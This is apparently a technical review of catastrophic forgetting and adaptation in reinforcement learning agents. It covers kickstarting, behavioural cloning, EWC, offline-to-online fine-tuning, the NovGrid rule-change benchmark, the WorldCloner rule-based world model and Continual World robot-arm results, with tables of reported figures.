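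A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean progress towards winning. According to the ICLR blog post *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment*, no approach has come close to finishing the game, and agents that maximise the score often stay on easy levels and kill the monsters that keep appearing there. The post proposes rewarding the number of map squares the agent sees for the first time. Wołczyk and colleagues' kickstarted agent also led on this measure, with 1,551 against 150 for plain fine-tuning.

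Later work has raised NetHack scores without fine-tuning a copy of an expert. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent from scratch for 30 billion steps over about two weeks. The agent switches between a sub-policy that earns points and one that restores health. With an added reward from a language model, it set a new record on the standard score task. Without the language model, its performance was still rising at the end of training. The paper did not compare it with the kickstarted agent. Training from scratch avoids the loss of pretrained skills but requires a simulator fast enough for billions of steps.

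Language models now also play the game. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) follows Claude Opus 5.5, which writes control programs and rules for itself as it gains experience. Claude scored 576 points in one early game and 25,822 in a later one. Some games of the kickstarted agent reached 50,000, but single games don't show which agent plays better on average. Storing a lesson outside the network didn't guarantee its use, since later agents sometimes bypassed their own rule about when to pray and died.

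### Montezuma's Revenge and a robot arm

In the other two experiments, the policy was pretrained only on the later part of the task. Montezuma's Revenge is a video game in which the player crosses rooms full of traps and rarely earns a reward. Wołczyk and colleagues pretrained a PPO agent on Room 7 and the rooms after it, then fine-tuned it on the whole game from Room 1. Room 7 did not change, so any loss of skill there was forgetting.

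The researchers regularly placed the agent in Room 7 to test it. With plain fine-tuning, its success rate there fell considerably while it practised in the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover at about 20 million steps, when the agent reached Room 7 on its own, but never returned to the pretrained level. With behavioural cloning or EWC, the success rate stayed close to that level throughout. The cloning agent's total reward rose above the plain agent's at about 20 million steps, when the preserved skill first became useful. EWC learned faster than plain fine-tuning but levelled off at a lower reward, possibly because its penalty on weight changes held back new learning.

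Pretraining taught the agents nothing specific about Room 1, yet both fine-tuned agents left it quickly, while an agent trained from scratch took a long time to escape the first two rooms. Some general ability to explore therefore carried over. This ability also seems to have faded in the plain agent, which later visited fewer rooms than the cloning agent and spent much of its time in Room 9.

In the robot task, a simulated arm had to complete four stages within one episode: hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall, and push an object around a wall. The pretrained SAC agent had mastered the last two stages but never trained on the first two. Plain fine-tuning did no better than training from scratch. With behavioural cloning, the agent completed all four stages in 80 per cent of episodes, an average success rate of about 95 per cent per stage. Episodic memory came second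 and EWC third.

Wołczyk and colleagues then varied the number of unfamiliar stages before the familiar ones. They measured forward transfer by learning speed, where 0 means that pretraining did not speed up learning and 1 is the maximum. The table gives the results for the last stage.

| Unfamiliar stages first | Plain fine-tuning | EWC | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
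| 2 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

For plain fine-tuning, none of the four values differs reliably from zero. One unfamiliar stage erased most of the benefit of pretraining.

When the two familiar stages came first, plain fine-tuning forgot nothing and did as well as the retention methods, or slightly better. The pretrained skills were therefore sound, and when the familiar stages came later, the agent lost those skills because it had to learn something else before it could use them. Even a small difference between stages could cause forgetting. In one sequence, the unfamiliar stages were copies of the familiar ones with a constant added to the sensor readings. A shift of 0.01 caused no forgetting, 0.1 caused some, and 1 caused complete forgetting.

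Larger networks did not reliably forget less. Behavioural cloning still worked well with only 100 stored samples, although the agent's old skills dipped more at the start.

### A new solution instead of the old one

Plain fine-tuning eventually regained some success on the two familiar stages. To find out whether the agent had recovered its old skill or learned a new one, Wołczyk and colleagues recorded the pretrained policy's actions in the last stage and calculated the probability that the fine-tuned policy assigned to each.

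After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, the agent still gave many of the old actions a high probability, but its success rate was already zero because losing part of the skill was enough to make an attempt fail. After 500,000 steps, the probabilities of the old actions had collapsed throughout the stage. The success rate later rose again, but these probabilities did not return to their original level, so the agent was succeeding with different actions.

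In a comparison of the networks' internal activations, the early layers of the policy network changed quickly, then moved back towards their original state when the agent reached the familiar stages again. The later layers and the critic did not move back. Some general features may therefore have survived or returned.

In another test, Wołczyk and colleagues reset the networks' last layer before fine-tuning, which kept the features but made the actions random. With behavioural cloning or EWC, the agent still learned faster than a fresh network, but more slowly than with the last layer intact, so both the features and the policy contributed to the benefit of pretraining. Using different actions does not by itself prove that the agent saved nothing, but the near-zero forward transfer also suggests this. One exception was a three-layer network, which at first forgot the old stages completely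 but relearned them fairly quickly.

### When the old policy is wrong

In all three experiments, the penalty protected parts of the old policy that were right, or nearly right. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that retaining a poor pretrained policy can keep the agent from improving. After an abrupt change, the old policy is usually wrong in at least some states.

Suppose an agent at a fork used to go left 95 per cent of the time. Then a barrier closes the left path, so going left now earns 0 and going right earns 1. The agent maximises its average reward minus λ times the KL penalty. With λ = 1, its best policy still goes left 78 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.1 it goes left 9 per cent of the time, and with λ = 0.01 about 1 per cent. But a λ small enough for the agent to unlearn this habit may also be too small to protect skills that still work elsewhere.

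One remedy is to reduce the penalty over time. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023), which also fine-tuned the Minecraft agent, started with λ = 0.1 and multiplied it by 0.999 after each round of training, so it fell to 0.01 after about 2,300 rounds. The penalty then protects skills early in training, when the risk of losing them is greatest. However, such a schedule applies equally to good and bad habits, and it ends the protection of far skills whether or not the agent has reached the far states.

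Even a better policy can be a bad guide for a single step. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that moving a policy towards a teacher that earns more does not always increase its own reward. Suppose an agent can retreat for a reward of 0, fight for 1 or open a treasure chest for 10:

| | Retreat | Fight | Open chest | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
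| Agent | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.59 |
| Teacher | 60% | 20% | 20% | 2.20 |
| Agent after one step towards the teacher | 59% | 39% | 1.3% | 0.52 |

The step is a gradient update on the KL penalty, with a learning rate of 1 on the scores that determine the agent's action probabilities. It changes common actions much more than rare ones, so the agent learns the teacher's bad habit of retreating long before it learns the valuable habit of opening chests.

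Some methods apply the pull more selectively. In *TADPO* (2026), which trains a policy for off-road driving, the agent learns from the teacher only where the teacher's return exceeds what the agent expects to earn itself. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) weights the teacher's advice by how much better than average each action is for the agent, and shows that the agent can then surpass the teacher. Both methods need a current estimate of how good the actions are. After an abrupt change, the teacher's earlier returns and the agent's own value estimates may both be out of date. At the fork, old records would still favour the closed path until the agent had tried it again.

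### From recorded data to live training

Much of the follow-up work concerns agents that first learn from a fixed set of recorded steps (offline) and then continue learning in the environment (online). The environment stays the same, but the training data change abruptly from a broad record to the agent's own current steps.

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, distinguish "unlearning", an initial drop from which the agent may recover, from "forgetting", after which recovery is nearly impossible. On a simulated kitchen task, the success rates of two standard methods fell to almost zero once the recorded data were removed, and did not recover. This happened because offline methods give low value estimates to actions missing from the recorded data, so that the agent does not rely on guesses. When the agent goes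 online, it meets such actions, and the low estimates spread to the states before them. The policy loses its skill before the values recover.

Their remedy is to collect 5,000 steps with the frozen pretrained policy before any training, so that the first updates use data close to what the policy was pretrained on. The agent then no longer needed the old data and learned faster than methods that kept training on it. Those methods avoided the initial collapse, but the old data slowed their later learning. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead adds a second value function for the online phase and trains it briefly beforehand, so that it does not disrupt the policy at the start.

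Whether an agent should stay close to its old policy or its old data depends on which performs better. In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) compared the average returns of the pretrained policy and the recorded data in 63 settings. They predicted that the agent should stay close to whichever had the higher return. The prediction was right in 45 settings, and the opposite held in three.

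Their results also show how much retention can hurt performance. The pretrained policy was better than the data in 32 settings, but a strong penalty beat the simple warm-up phase in only five of them, where the policy was already close to optimal. In 23 settings the policy was worse than the data, and in 13 of these it was better to erase the network completely and train on the old data and new experience together. The environment stayed the same in all 63 settings. After an abrupt change, an agent can measure how well its old policy does now, but the returns in the old data come from the environment before the change, so comparing the two may be misleading.

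If the old data are gone, behavioural cloning can itself cause forgetting. In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose pretraining included a cloning objective that continued during fine-tuning. Wołczyk and colleagues used cloning to rehearse old states, but these agents had only their own recent actions to copy, so the policy learned to imitate its own narrowing behaviour. Changing the weight of the objective by a factor of ten in either direction did not help, but stopping it did. Stopping at the start of fine-tuning worked best, and stopping at any later point was still better than not stopping. The table shows success rates after a million online steps.

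| Cloning stops after | Task with two cubes | Ant football |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 200,000 steps | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 500,000 steps | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 800,000 steps | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.19 |

In the simplest method, the frozen network only proposes actions, and a critic that keeps learning picks the best one. The agent can therefore improve without changing the network's knowledge of which actions are sensible. This worked even when the pretraining data were poor, but it needed a network that can represent several different good actions in the same state. Performance collapsed with a simpler policy that spreads its choices around a single action.

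This arrangement could also help an agent whose old policy is partly wrong. If the frozen network goes right at the fork 5 per cent of the time, a set of 32 proposals would include the right-hand path at least once in 81 per cent of cases, and the critic could learn to choose it. If the network goes right only 0.1 per cent of the time, this falls to 3 per cent. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) therefore changes the pretraining so that the copy keeps at least a fixed share of the probability the demonstrator gave each action. A copy that keeps a tenth of an action's probability needs about ten times as many samples as the demonstrator to find that action.

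Islam and colleagues expect a frozen network to work well as long as the environment's dynamics stay the same. If the dynamics change drastically, the network may never propose the actions the agent now needs.

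## A door that needs a different key

The agents that lost their skills during fine-tuning all played by fixed rules. If the rules change, an agent also has to find out what is different before it can decide which skills to keep. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) provides a test environment for this case, built from small grid worlds in which an agent walks, turns, picks up keys and opens doors to reach a goal square. The software replaces some of the rules at an episode the experimenter chooses, and the agent gets no notice of the change. The goal, the list of actions and the format of the observations stay the same. The eleven sample changes include a door that needs two keys, a forward step that covers two squares, and a load that slows the agent down.

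### Barriers, deltas and shortcuts

NovGrid sorts changes by their effect on the best solution. A barrier change makes it longer. For example, a door that needed one key now needs two, or lava that was safe to cross becomes deadly. A shortcut change makes it shorter, as when the door no longer needs a key or deadly lava becomes safe. A delta change leaves the length about the same but requires different actions, as when the blue key opens the door instead of the yellow one.

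These classes describe how long the new solution is, which is a poor guide to how much of the old knowledge still holds. Changing the key makes only one fact false. The agent's knowledge of how to walk, where the door is and how to reach the goal is still correct. But the agent earns a reward only at the goal, so if it always fetches the yellow key, it now earns nothing.

Balloch measures the initial drop in score, the number of steps to recovery, the score after one episode under the new rules, and the final score. None of these involves testing the agent again under the original rules, so they measure recovery rather than forgetting.

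### Exploring after the change

An agent that keeps to its old route collects little evidence about new rules. Balloch therefore compared plain PPO with ten versions of PPO that each added an exploration method. The agents first learned a task, and then the rules changed. Four of the methods show the range:

- NoisyNets adds random noise to some of the network's weights, so the agent's behaviour varies.
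- RE3 gives a bonus for reaching states unlike the others the agent has visited.
- DIAYN draws a random label for each episode and rewards behaviour from which a second network can guess the label. Different labels therefore come to produce different behaviour.
- ICM gives a bonus when the agent predicts the next state badly, but considers only features that help to infer the agent's own action.

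Four of the five changes took place in grid worlds. In the fifth, the thigh of a simulated two-legged walker doubled in length. The table shows the average number of steps to recovery, in millions.

| Change | Kind | PPO | NoisyNets | RE3 | DIAYN | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different key opens the door | Delta | 1.50 | 0.97 | 1.21 | 1.52 | 1.57 |
| Longer thigh | Delta | 3.40 | 1.69 | 4.32 | 1.66 | 4.18 |
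| Safe lava turns deadly | Barrier | 2.56 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 3.65 | 7.58 |
| Lava replaces walls | Barrier | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Deadly lava turns safe | Shortcut | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

After the key changed, plain PPO needed about 1.5 million steps to recover and NoisyNets 0.97 million. A delta change makes the new task about as hard as the old one, so the steps needed to learn the original task are a reasonable estimate of the steps needed to learn the new one from scratch. PPO had needed 2.56 million steps for the original task and NoisyNets 2.45 million, so the earlier training saved PPO about 41 per cent of the steps and NoisyNets about 61 per cent. Both still needed about a million steps or more to adjust to a single changed fact.

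Earlier training saved more time on the walker task than on the door task. PPO had needed 8 million steps to learn to walk and recovered in 3.4 million, and NoisyNets and DIAYN each recovered in about a quarter of their original training time. Balloch's explanation is that the best joint movements for a long thigh are close to those for a short one, so the agent can find them with a little random variation. This doesn't help with the key, because no action is halfway between fetching the yellow key and fetching the blue one.

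### Averages that leave out the failures

When safe lava turned deadly, the runs that recovered took an average of 2.56 million steps with PPO, 0.90 million with RE3 and 7.58 million with ICM. Many runs did not recover, and Balloch's appendix gives the share that did.

We can also use the appendix to estimate how much training it takes to learn the deadly maze from scratch, because agents in the reverse experiment, where deadly lava turns safe, first learned the deadly maze from random weights. The last column below roughly corrects for failures by counting 5 million steps for each failed run, which is the training time the appendix lists for after the change.

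| Method | From scratch (millions of steps) | Recovery, successful runs only | Runs that recovered | Average with failures at 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.70 | 2.56 | 60% | 3.5 |
| NoisyNets | 1.31 | 0.96 | 80% | 1.8 |
| RE3 | 1.86 | 0.90 | 20% | 4.2 |
| ICM | 1.80 | 7.58 | 30% | – |

ICM has no entry in the last column because its average recovery time exceeds the listed limit, so some runs must have lasted longer than the appendix states. With a longer limit, RE3 would fall further behind PPO.

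RE3 recovered fastest on average, but only about two in ten of its runs recovered at all. NoisyNets was both fast and fairly reliable. It also scored higher than RE3 on Balloch's second overall measure, which averages the final score on the old task with the mean score during training on the new one and includes runs that never recovered. NoisyNets scored 0.84, PPO 0.74, RE3 0.68 and ICM 0.54. Balloch concludes from all five changes that randomness and diversity help adaptation most, but on this barrier the evidence for RE3 comes from its few successful runs.

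PPO took longer to recover than to learn the deadly maze from scratch, which would be negative transfer. The comparison is uncertain, though, because recovery times varied by about 2 million steps around their mean and both sets of figures leave out failed runs. The results give no sign that PPO benefited from its earlier training.

### Why a harder world can be like a second task

Balloch compares adapting to an extreme barrier to learning two separate tasks with no prior knowledge. An earlier experiment helps to show why. In *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023) tested agents in a maze of eight by eight squares, with a pool of lava along the side nearest the goal. An agent that reaches the goal after t steps earns 1 − t/640, according to the dissertation. Agents that crossed safe lava scored 0.992, or about 5 steps. Once the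 lava was deadly, the best agents scored about 0.972, or about 18 steps.

An agent that always walks across the lava has no reason to learn the way through the rest of the maze. After the change, its route ends in death, and it earns nothing until it happens to reach the goal by the long way. A new agent has to do the same search, but it starts with random actions instead of a strong habit of walking into the lava. The old agent's skill at turning and moving is still useful, but learning that skill is the smaller part of the problem. In Balloch's comparison, PPO needed only 71,000 steps to learn the maze with safe lava, so there was little earlier training to reuse.

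### Why an easier world can go unnoticed

If deadly lava becomes safe, the 18-step route still works and the agent's score does not fall. The agent could discover the change only by stepping onto the lava, which it has learned to avoid. If the shortcut crosses three squares of lava and the trained policy still chooses each of those three steps 1 per cent of the time, the agent will cross about once in a million attempts. Even a successful crossing raises the score by only 0.02.

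The same small difference makes the recovery figures for this change hard to interpret. If the shortcut scores 0.991, the recovery threshold is 95 per cent of that, or 0.94. An agent on the old route scores 0.972, so it would count as recovered without finding the shortcut. This is probably why six of the eleven agents in Balloch's comparison, including plain PPO, counted as recovered after the same 20,500 steps, with no variation between runs. ICM was one of the six, although its learning curves show that it did not reliably find the shortcut.

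NoisyNets, the best method on deadly lava, also often missed the shortcut, while DIAYN did well. Balloch suspects that safe lava gave DIAYN new ways to make its behaviours distinguishable, which earns it a bonus. He also notes that many agents explore less as training goes on. If these agents had, most or even all of them might have kept to the old route.

Balloch, Lin and colleagues point out that if a locked door becomes unlocked, an agent that has stopped exploring may keep fetching the key forever.

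### A map that is nearly right

A world model should make adaptation easier, because a change that disrupts the whole policy may affect only a small part of the environment's dynamics. When the lock changes, the model needs a new prediction for only one action in front of one door, but the policy has to change from the agent's first step because the blue key is somewhere else. In the earlier example with 13 states, closing one step of the short route changed the best action in six states.

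A nearly correct model can still be useless for planning. Suppose the route to the goal takes 18 steps and the model is wrong only about the unlocking step. It predicts the other 17 correctly, but every trip it simulates with the yellow key wrongly ends in success. Training usually minimises the average error of single-step predictions, which gives this one mistake little weight.

The world model also becomes more specialised in the policy's most common route as training goes on, because it learns from the steps the policy takes. Balloch compares the agent to a commuter whose mental map has shrunk to the usual road to work. When that road closes, the map shows no alternative, so the commuter has to correct the map and find a new route at the same time.

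The world model and the policy also have conflicting aims, which researchers call objective mismatch. The world model is trained to predict accurately everywhere, while the policy needs accurate predictions only where they affect the reward. Balloch cites earlier work in which a more accurate general model led to a worse policy than a less accurate model focused on the task.

### Repairing a rule

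Balloch and colleagues replaced the neural world model with a list of explicit rules. Their agent, WorldCloner, still trains a neural policy with PPO. Each rule gives the states in which it applies, an action, and the effect of that action. It describes the states with ranges, such as "x-position from 1 to 3", or sets of values, such as "carrying the yellow key".

After every step, the agent compares what happened with its rules. There are four cases:

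1. A rule predicted the effect correctly, so nothing changes.
2. No rule fits, so the agent adds one that covers only the state it was in.
3. A rule has the right action and effect, but the state lies outside its range. The agent widens the range.
4. A rule covers the state and the action but predicts the wrong effect. The agent splits the rule's range around the exception and adds a new rule for it.

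Suppose an agent has a rule that a forward step raises its x-position by 1 at positions 1 to 3. If the step also works at position 6, the agent widens the range to 1–6, so the rule now covers positions 4 and 5, which the agent has never tried. If it then bumps into a wall at position 4, it splits the range into 1–3 and 5–6 and records that a forward step at 4 has no effect. Its predictions for the other positions stay the same, whereas updating a neural network could change them.

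In an empty grid, the rules' predictions were almost perfect after about 2,000 steps. To save computation, WorldCloner stops learning once the policy has also converged. It resumes learning when the same rule fails twice in a row or when its predictions for the same state fail on more than two visits in a row. This simple form of change detection suits a world without randomness.

### Practising with the repaired rules

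When the lock changes, the agent carries the yellow key to the door and tries to unlock it, but nothing happens. The old unlocking rule covers only this situation, so splitting it leaves nothing. The agent deletes the old rule and adds a new one that the action has no effect.

The policy then resumes training on a mixture of 60 per cent real experience and 40 per cent experience that the rules generate. In these imagined episodes, the agent can repeatedly bring the yellow key to the door and fail to open it. The value of that state falls, and the agent begins to try other things. Eventually it brings the blue key to the real door and opens it. It adds a rule for this and can then practise the new route in imagined episodes too.

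The imagined practice helps the agent more quickly unlearn the old route and learn the new one, but the agent has to discover in the real environment that the blue key works.

Balloch and colleagues compared WorldCloner with plain PPO and with DreamerV2, which has a neural world model and trains its policy only in imagination. The table shows the average steps to recovery over three runs.

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
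|---|---|---|---|
| Different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Safe lava turns deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |
| Deadly lava turns safe | 139,000 | Never | 83,000 |

WorldCloner beat PPO on all three changes. But DreamerV2 recovered from the changed key in little more than half as many steps as WorldCloner, and the two performed about equally when lava turned deadly. Results varied widely between runs. In some runs, both agents found the new solution early but did not settle on it.

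WorldCloner's clear advantage over DreamerV2 was on the shortcut, which DreamerV2 did not find in 2.5 million steps. DreamerV2's world model still predicted that lava was deadly, so its policy learned in imagination to avoid lava. The agent never stepped on real lava, so the world model never received the experience that would have corrected it. PPO and WorldCloner also learn from real steps, and small variations in their behaviour eventually led them across the lava, but both took more than 25,000 steps to react.

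WorldCloner needed far less computation than DreamerV2, making 1.6 million policy updates after the key changed, compared with DreamerV2's 382 million. If real steps are slow or dangerous and computation is plentiful, as with many robots, DreamerV2's faster recovery may matter more than the extra computation.

When the key changed, the agent could repair its rule after a single failed attempt, but recovery still took nearly a million steps. The agent spent almost all of that time finding the blue key and retraining the neural policy. More imagined practice did not solve this, because agents with more than 40 per cent imagined practice did not regain their full performance.

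WorldCloner was also tested under easy conditions. The simulator gave its rule learner the type, colour and position of every object, the direction the agent faced, what it carried and whether the door was locked. A robot with a camera would have to extract these facts from images, and the accuracy of its rules would depend on that step. The worlds were tiny too. For one fixed layout, 36 squares, four directions, three possibilities for the carried key (none, yellow or blue) and three door conditions give about 1,300 combinations, leaving aside where the keys lie.

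Balloch acknowledges that the rule learner has no performance guarantees and that he applied it only to discrete worlds without randomness. He expects the number of rules to become very large for a machine with complicated continuous movements. An alternative is to meta-learn a neural dynamics model across many variations in advance, so that a few observations are enough to adjust it.

### Choosing different data for the model and the policy

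Balloch also tried to speed up adaptation in a purely neural agent by changing which stored steps it trains on. DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, updates its world model on a batch drawn from its replay buffer. It then trains the actor and the critic on imagined sequences that start from the states in that batch. All three parts therefore learn from the same data, although they need different data after the environment changes.

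The world model should train on the steps it predicts badly, especially recent ones. The critic should train on the steps where its value estimates are worst. The actor relies on those estimates, so it should train on steps where they are already fairly accurate. Balloch's method, dual-objective priority sampling (DOPS), makes these selections in sequence.

For the world model, it takes 80 per cent of the batch according to an existing method, Curious Replay, and the other 20 per cent at random. Curious Replay gives each stored step i the priority

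p(i) = c β^ν + (|L| + ε)^α

Here ν is the number of times the agent has already trained on the step, and L is the world model's most recent loss on it. The other symbols are constants. If β is 0.7, the first term falls to about 3 per cent of its original size after ten uses. New steps therefore get a high priority, and so do old steps that the model still predicts badly. The random share keeps some ordinary experience in every batch.

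The agent then imagines a sequence from each starting state and sorts the sequences by the critic's error. With Balloch's settings, the critic trains on the two-thirds with the largest errors and the actor on the two-thirds with the smallest, so both train on the middle third.

Large errors can themselves cause forgetting because they produce large changes to the weights. DOPS therefore uses a loss that grows with the square of the error up to an error of 1 and linearly above that. An error of 10 gives a loss of 9.5 instead of 50, and the gradient with respect to the critic's estimate is a tenth as large.

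Balloch reports results for the simulated walker, with five runs per method. The thigh grew from 0.175 to 0.3 metres in one experiment and shrank by the same amount in the other. DOPS had its clearest gain before any change, when the agents were learning to walk from scratch and Curious Replay alone needed about twice as many steps to reach the same reward. After the change, DOPS was more stable than Curious Replay but not clearly faster. When the thigh became shorter, DOPS adapted about 1.5 times as fast as random sampling.

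DOPS thus seems to be a better way to train Dreamer in general, but the results do not show that it preserves more of the old skill. The from-scratch curves cover both thigh lengths, so they could serve as a baseline for adaptation, but Balloch doesn't say how many steps the earlier training saved. The chapter also describes tests with the changed key, with lava in place of walls, and with a four-legged body of changing density, but it reports no results for them.

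### Concepts inside a neural world model

WorldCloner's separate rules avoided the interference that shared weights cause in a neural network. Balloch gives the example of a drone that has learned to follow cars along roads. If it is then trained to follow other drones, it may forget what it learned about roads and have to relearn it for a later task that needs it.

His concept-bottleneck world model is an attempt to combine a neural network with separate pieces of knowledge. It adds a layer to a Dreamer agent. The layer contains one vector, a short list of numbers, for each named concept, and one more for whatever the named concepts leave out. In his experiments, most of the concepts were objects that could be in the scene, such as a bowl or a cup. The parts of the model that predict the next image and the reward receive only this layer, so they must use the concepts.

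For each concept, the network produces one vector for "present" and one for "absent", and estimates the probability p that the concept is present. It then passes on a mixture:

concept vector = p × (present vector) + (1 − p) × (absent vector)

Two additional losses shape the layer during training. One compares p with a label for whether the object is present. The other penalises overlap between the concept vectors and the leftover vector, which discourages the network from storing the same information in both.

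Balloch tested the model on a simulated robot arm that picks up and moves objects. The model first trained on 50 recorded demonstrations of each of 90 such tasks. It then learned one new task by trial and error and finally had to adapt to a changed version of it. After the first stage, it identified the concepts correctly 91.9 per cent of the time on average, although many objects were small or partly hidden. When Balloch switched off the concept "moka pot" and switched on "pan", the pots faded out of the predicted image and a pan appeared, which showed that the predictions depended on the concepts.

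For the adaptation test, he compared three versions of the agent. All had the extra layer, but one trained with neither additional loss, one with only the overlap penalty, and one with both. The version with both losses adapted faster than the other two when the robot had to pick up a different object, or when an object started or stopped blocking its path. When only the starting position of the robot or the target object changed, all three adapted about equally well.

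This pattern fits the choice of concepts. The labels identified which objects were present but not where they were, and the full version had no advantage when only positions changed. The method protects knowledge that the designer labeled before the change.

Balloch also checked directly whether the network kept what was still valid. He measured the cosine distance between each concept's vector before and after adaptation, which is 0 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 1 for vectors at right angles. In the full version, the vectors for concepts that mattered to the changed task moved more than the others. Agents with only the overlap penalty also preserved concepts fairly well, but their results varied more between runs.

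However, preserving a concept does not guarantee preserving a skill, since the network may still represent the bowl in the same way after the policy has forgotten how to grasp it. Balloch does not return the robot to its original task, which would show whether it had forgotten anything it could still use. He also leaves plain Dreamer out of the adaptation comparison and does not report how much training the changed tasks take from scratch. The experiment therefore shows that labelled concepts did better than the other versions of the same layer, but not how much training the robot saved by keeping its old knowledge.

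## Robot-arm tasks remembered but not reused

An agent that keeps its old skills could also use them to learn new tasks faster. Several teams have measured how much training this saves a simulated robot arm on a sequence of tasks, and in most cases it saves little or none.

### Ten tasks, learned twice

Wołczyk and colleagues built the 2021 benchmark Continual World to measure how much earlier tasks help with later ones. Its tasks come from Meta-World, a collection of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as hammering in a nail, closing a tap and unplugging a peg. The agent receives the positions of the gripper and the objects, and controls the gripper's movement and grip. The objects and the reward change from task to task, but the arm always responds to its controls in the same way, so what an agent has learned about moving the gripper stays valid.

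The main sequence has ten tasks, and the agent goes through it twice, training for a million steps on each task each time. Wołczyk and colleagues trained SAC agents, told them which task was running, and gave the network a new output layer for each task. They measured forward transfer with their learning-speed formula. A score of 0.2 means the agent failed a fifth less often during training than a fresh network did, and −0.2 means it failed a fifth more often. If the arm switches abruptly from always failing to always succeeding, the score is also the share of steps saved. A task that takes a fresh network 500,000 steps would then take 400,000 at a score of 0.2 and 600,000 at −0.2.

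To measure how much learning one task could help with another, they trained a network on one task and fine-tuned it on another, for every pair of tasks. Only a few pairs showed negative transfer, and it was mild. For each task in the sequence, they then picked the earlier task that had helped most. Transfer in these best cases averages 0.46, and an agent that remembered everything useful should do at least that well.

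| Method | Final success rate | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Equal penalty on all weight changes | 0.43 | 0.02 | −0.71 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Replay of all old steps | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |

PackNet freezes the weights that each task uses. It kept every skill, but its forward transfer was no better than that of plain fine-tuning, which forgot almost everything. Both penalty methods prevented forgetting, but agents trained with them learned new tasks more slowly than agents starting from scratch. The agent that replayed all its old steps failed more than twice as often as a fresh network. Wołczyk and colleagues suspect this happened because its critic had to fit the old tasks along with the new one.

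Forward transfer was lower in the second round than in the first, even though the agent had already learned the tasks. It fell from 0.32 to 0.08 with fine-tuning and from 0.21 to 0.17 with PackNet. Part of the cause is that the program empties the replay buffer at each change of task and refills it with random movements, so the agent relearns the task from poor data even if its network still contains a good policy. When Wołczyk and colleagues kept the buffer, or collected the new data with the current policy, transfer from a task to itself improved.

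*Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* follows up this idea with ClonEx-SAC, an agent that rehearses stored examples of its old policies and also uses those policies to explore at the start of a new task. It reached a final success rate of 0.87 and a forward transfer of 0.54, above the reference of 0.46. Old skills can therefore speed up learning on this benchmark if the agent uses them to explore.

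An unhelpful task in between can still reduce the benefit of an earlier one. Wołczyk and colleagues tested sequences of three tasks, A, B and C, in which A helps with C but B does not. Agents that learned all three did worse on C than agents that went straight from A to C. This happened even with PackNet, which had kept its weights for A intact.

### Masks, columns and stored policies

Three methods prevent forgetting completely by never changing the weights that an old task uses.

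PackNet divides a single network among the tasks. After training on a task, it removes the smallest of the weights it just trained, briefly retrains the rest and freezes them. The removed weights become available for the next task. A mask records which weights belong to which task. When the arm returns to task 3, the network uses only the weights of tasks 1 to 3, so it computes exactly what it did when training on task 3 ended.

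If PackNet divides 1,000 weights equally among ten tasks, the tenth task can use the 900 weights frozen after earlier tasks but can adjust only its own 100. In Continual World, PackNet needed about 50 per cent more parameters and 15 per cent more time than fine-tuning. The designer must know the number of tasks in advance to divide the network, and the agent must know which task is running to choose the mask. PackNet also reserved new weights for the second round, although the tasks were the same as in the first.

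A progressive network adds a new network, called a column, for each task and freezes the earlier ones. Side connections feed the activations of the frozen columns into the layers of the new column, which can learn to use or ignore them. The network never runs out of capacity for new tasks, but its memory use grows quickly. In the simplest design, ten columns need 45 sets of side connections. If each set is as large as the connections between two layers of a column, the connections at that depth take 5.5 times as much memory as they would in ten separate networks.

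CompoNet, the method in *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adds a module for each new task. The module receives the current state and the outputs of the frozen modules from earlier tasks. An attention mechanism computes a weighted sum of the old outputs, which the module can combine with a policy of its own. For example, if three old policies output gripper movements of 1, −1 and 0.2, and their weights are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the weighted sum is 0.64. The number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of tasks. The paper reports that CompoNet learns within a few steps when some combination of old policies solves the new task, and learns without interference when none does.

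Progressive networks and CompoNet also need the current task's identity to select the right column or module. In *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Caccia, Mueller and colleagues study agents without this information. Their agent combines replay with a network that has a memory of recent steps, and they report that it can learn faster by inferring how a new task relates to old ones.

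### Perfect memory, no saving

In *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on three sequences of ten Meta-World tasks. They trained SAC agents for a million steps per task and repeated each experiment ten times. In the first sequence, the arm presses buttons, slides plates, opens and closes a window, unplugs a peg, pulls a handle and closes a door. They measured forward transfer against a network that they reset to random weights before every task. All columns but the last refer to the first sequence.

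| Method | Final success rate | Forgetting | Forward transfer | Forward transfer, average of three sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset before each task | 0.090 | 0.800 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.070 | 0.480 | −0.294 | −0.265 |
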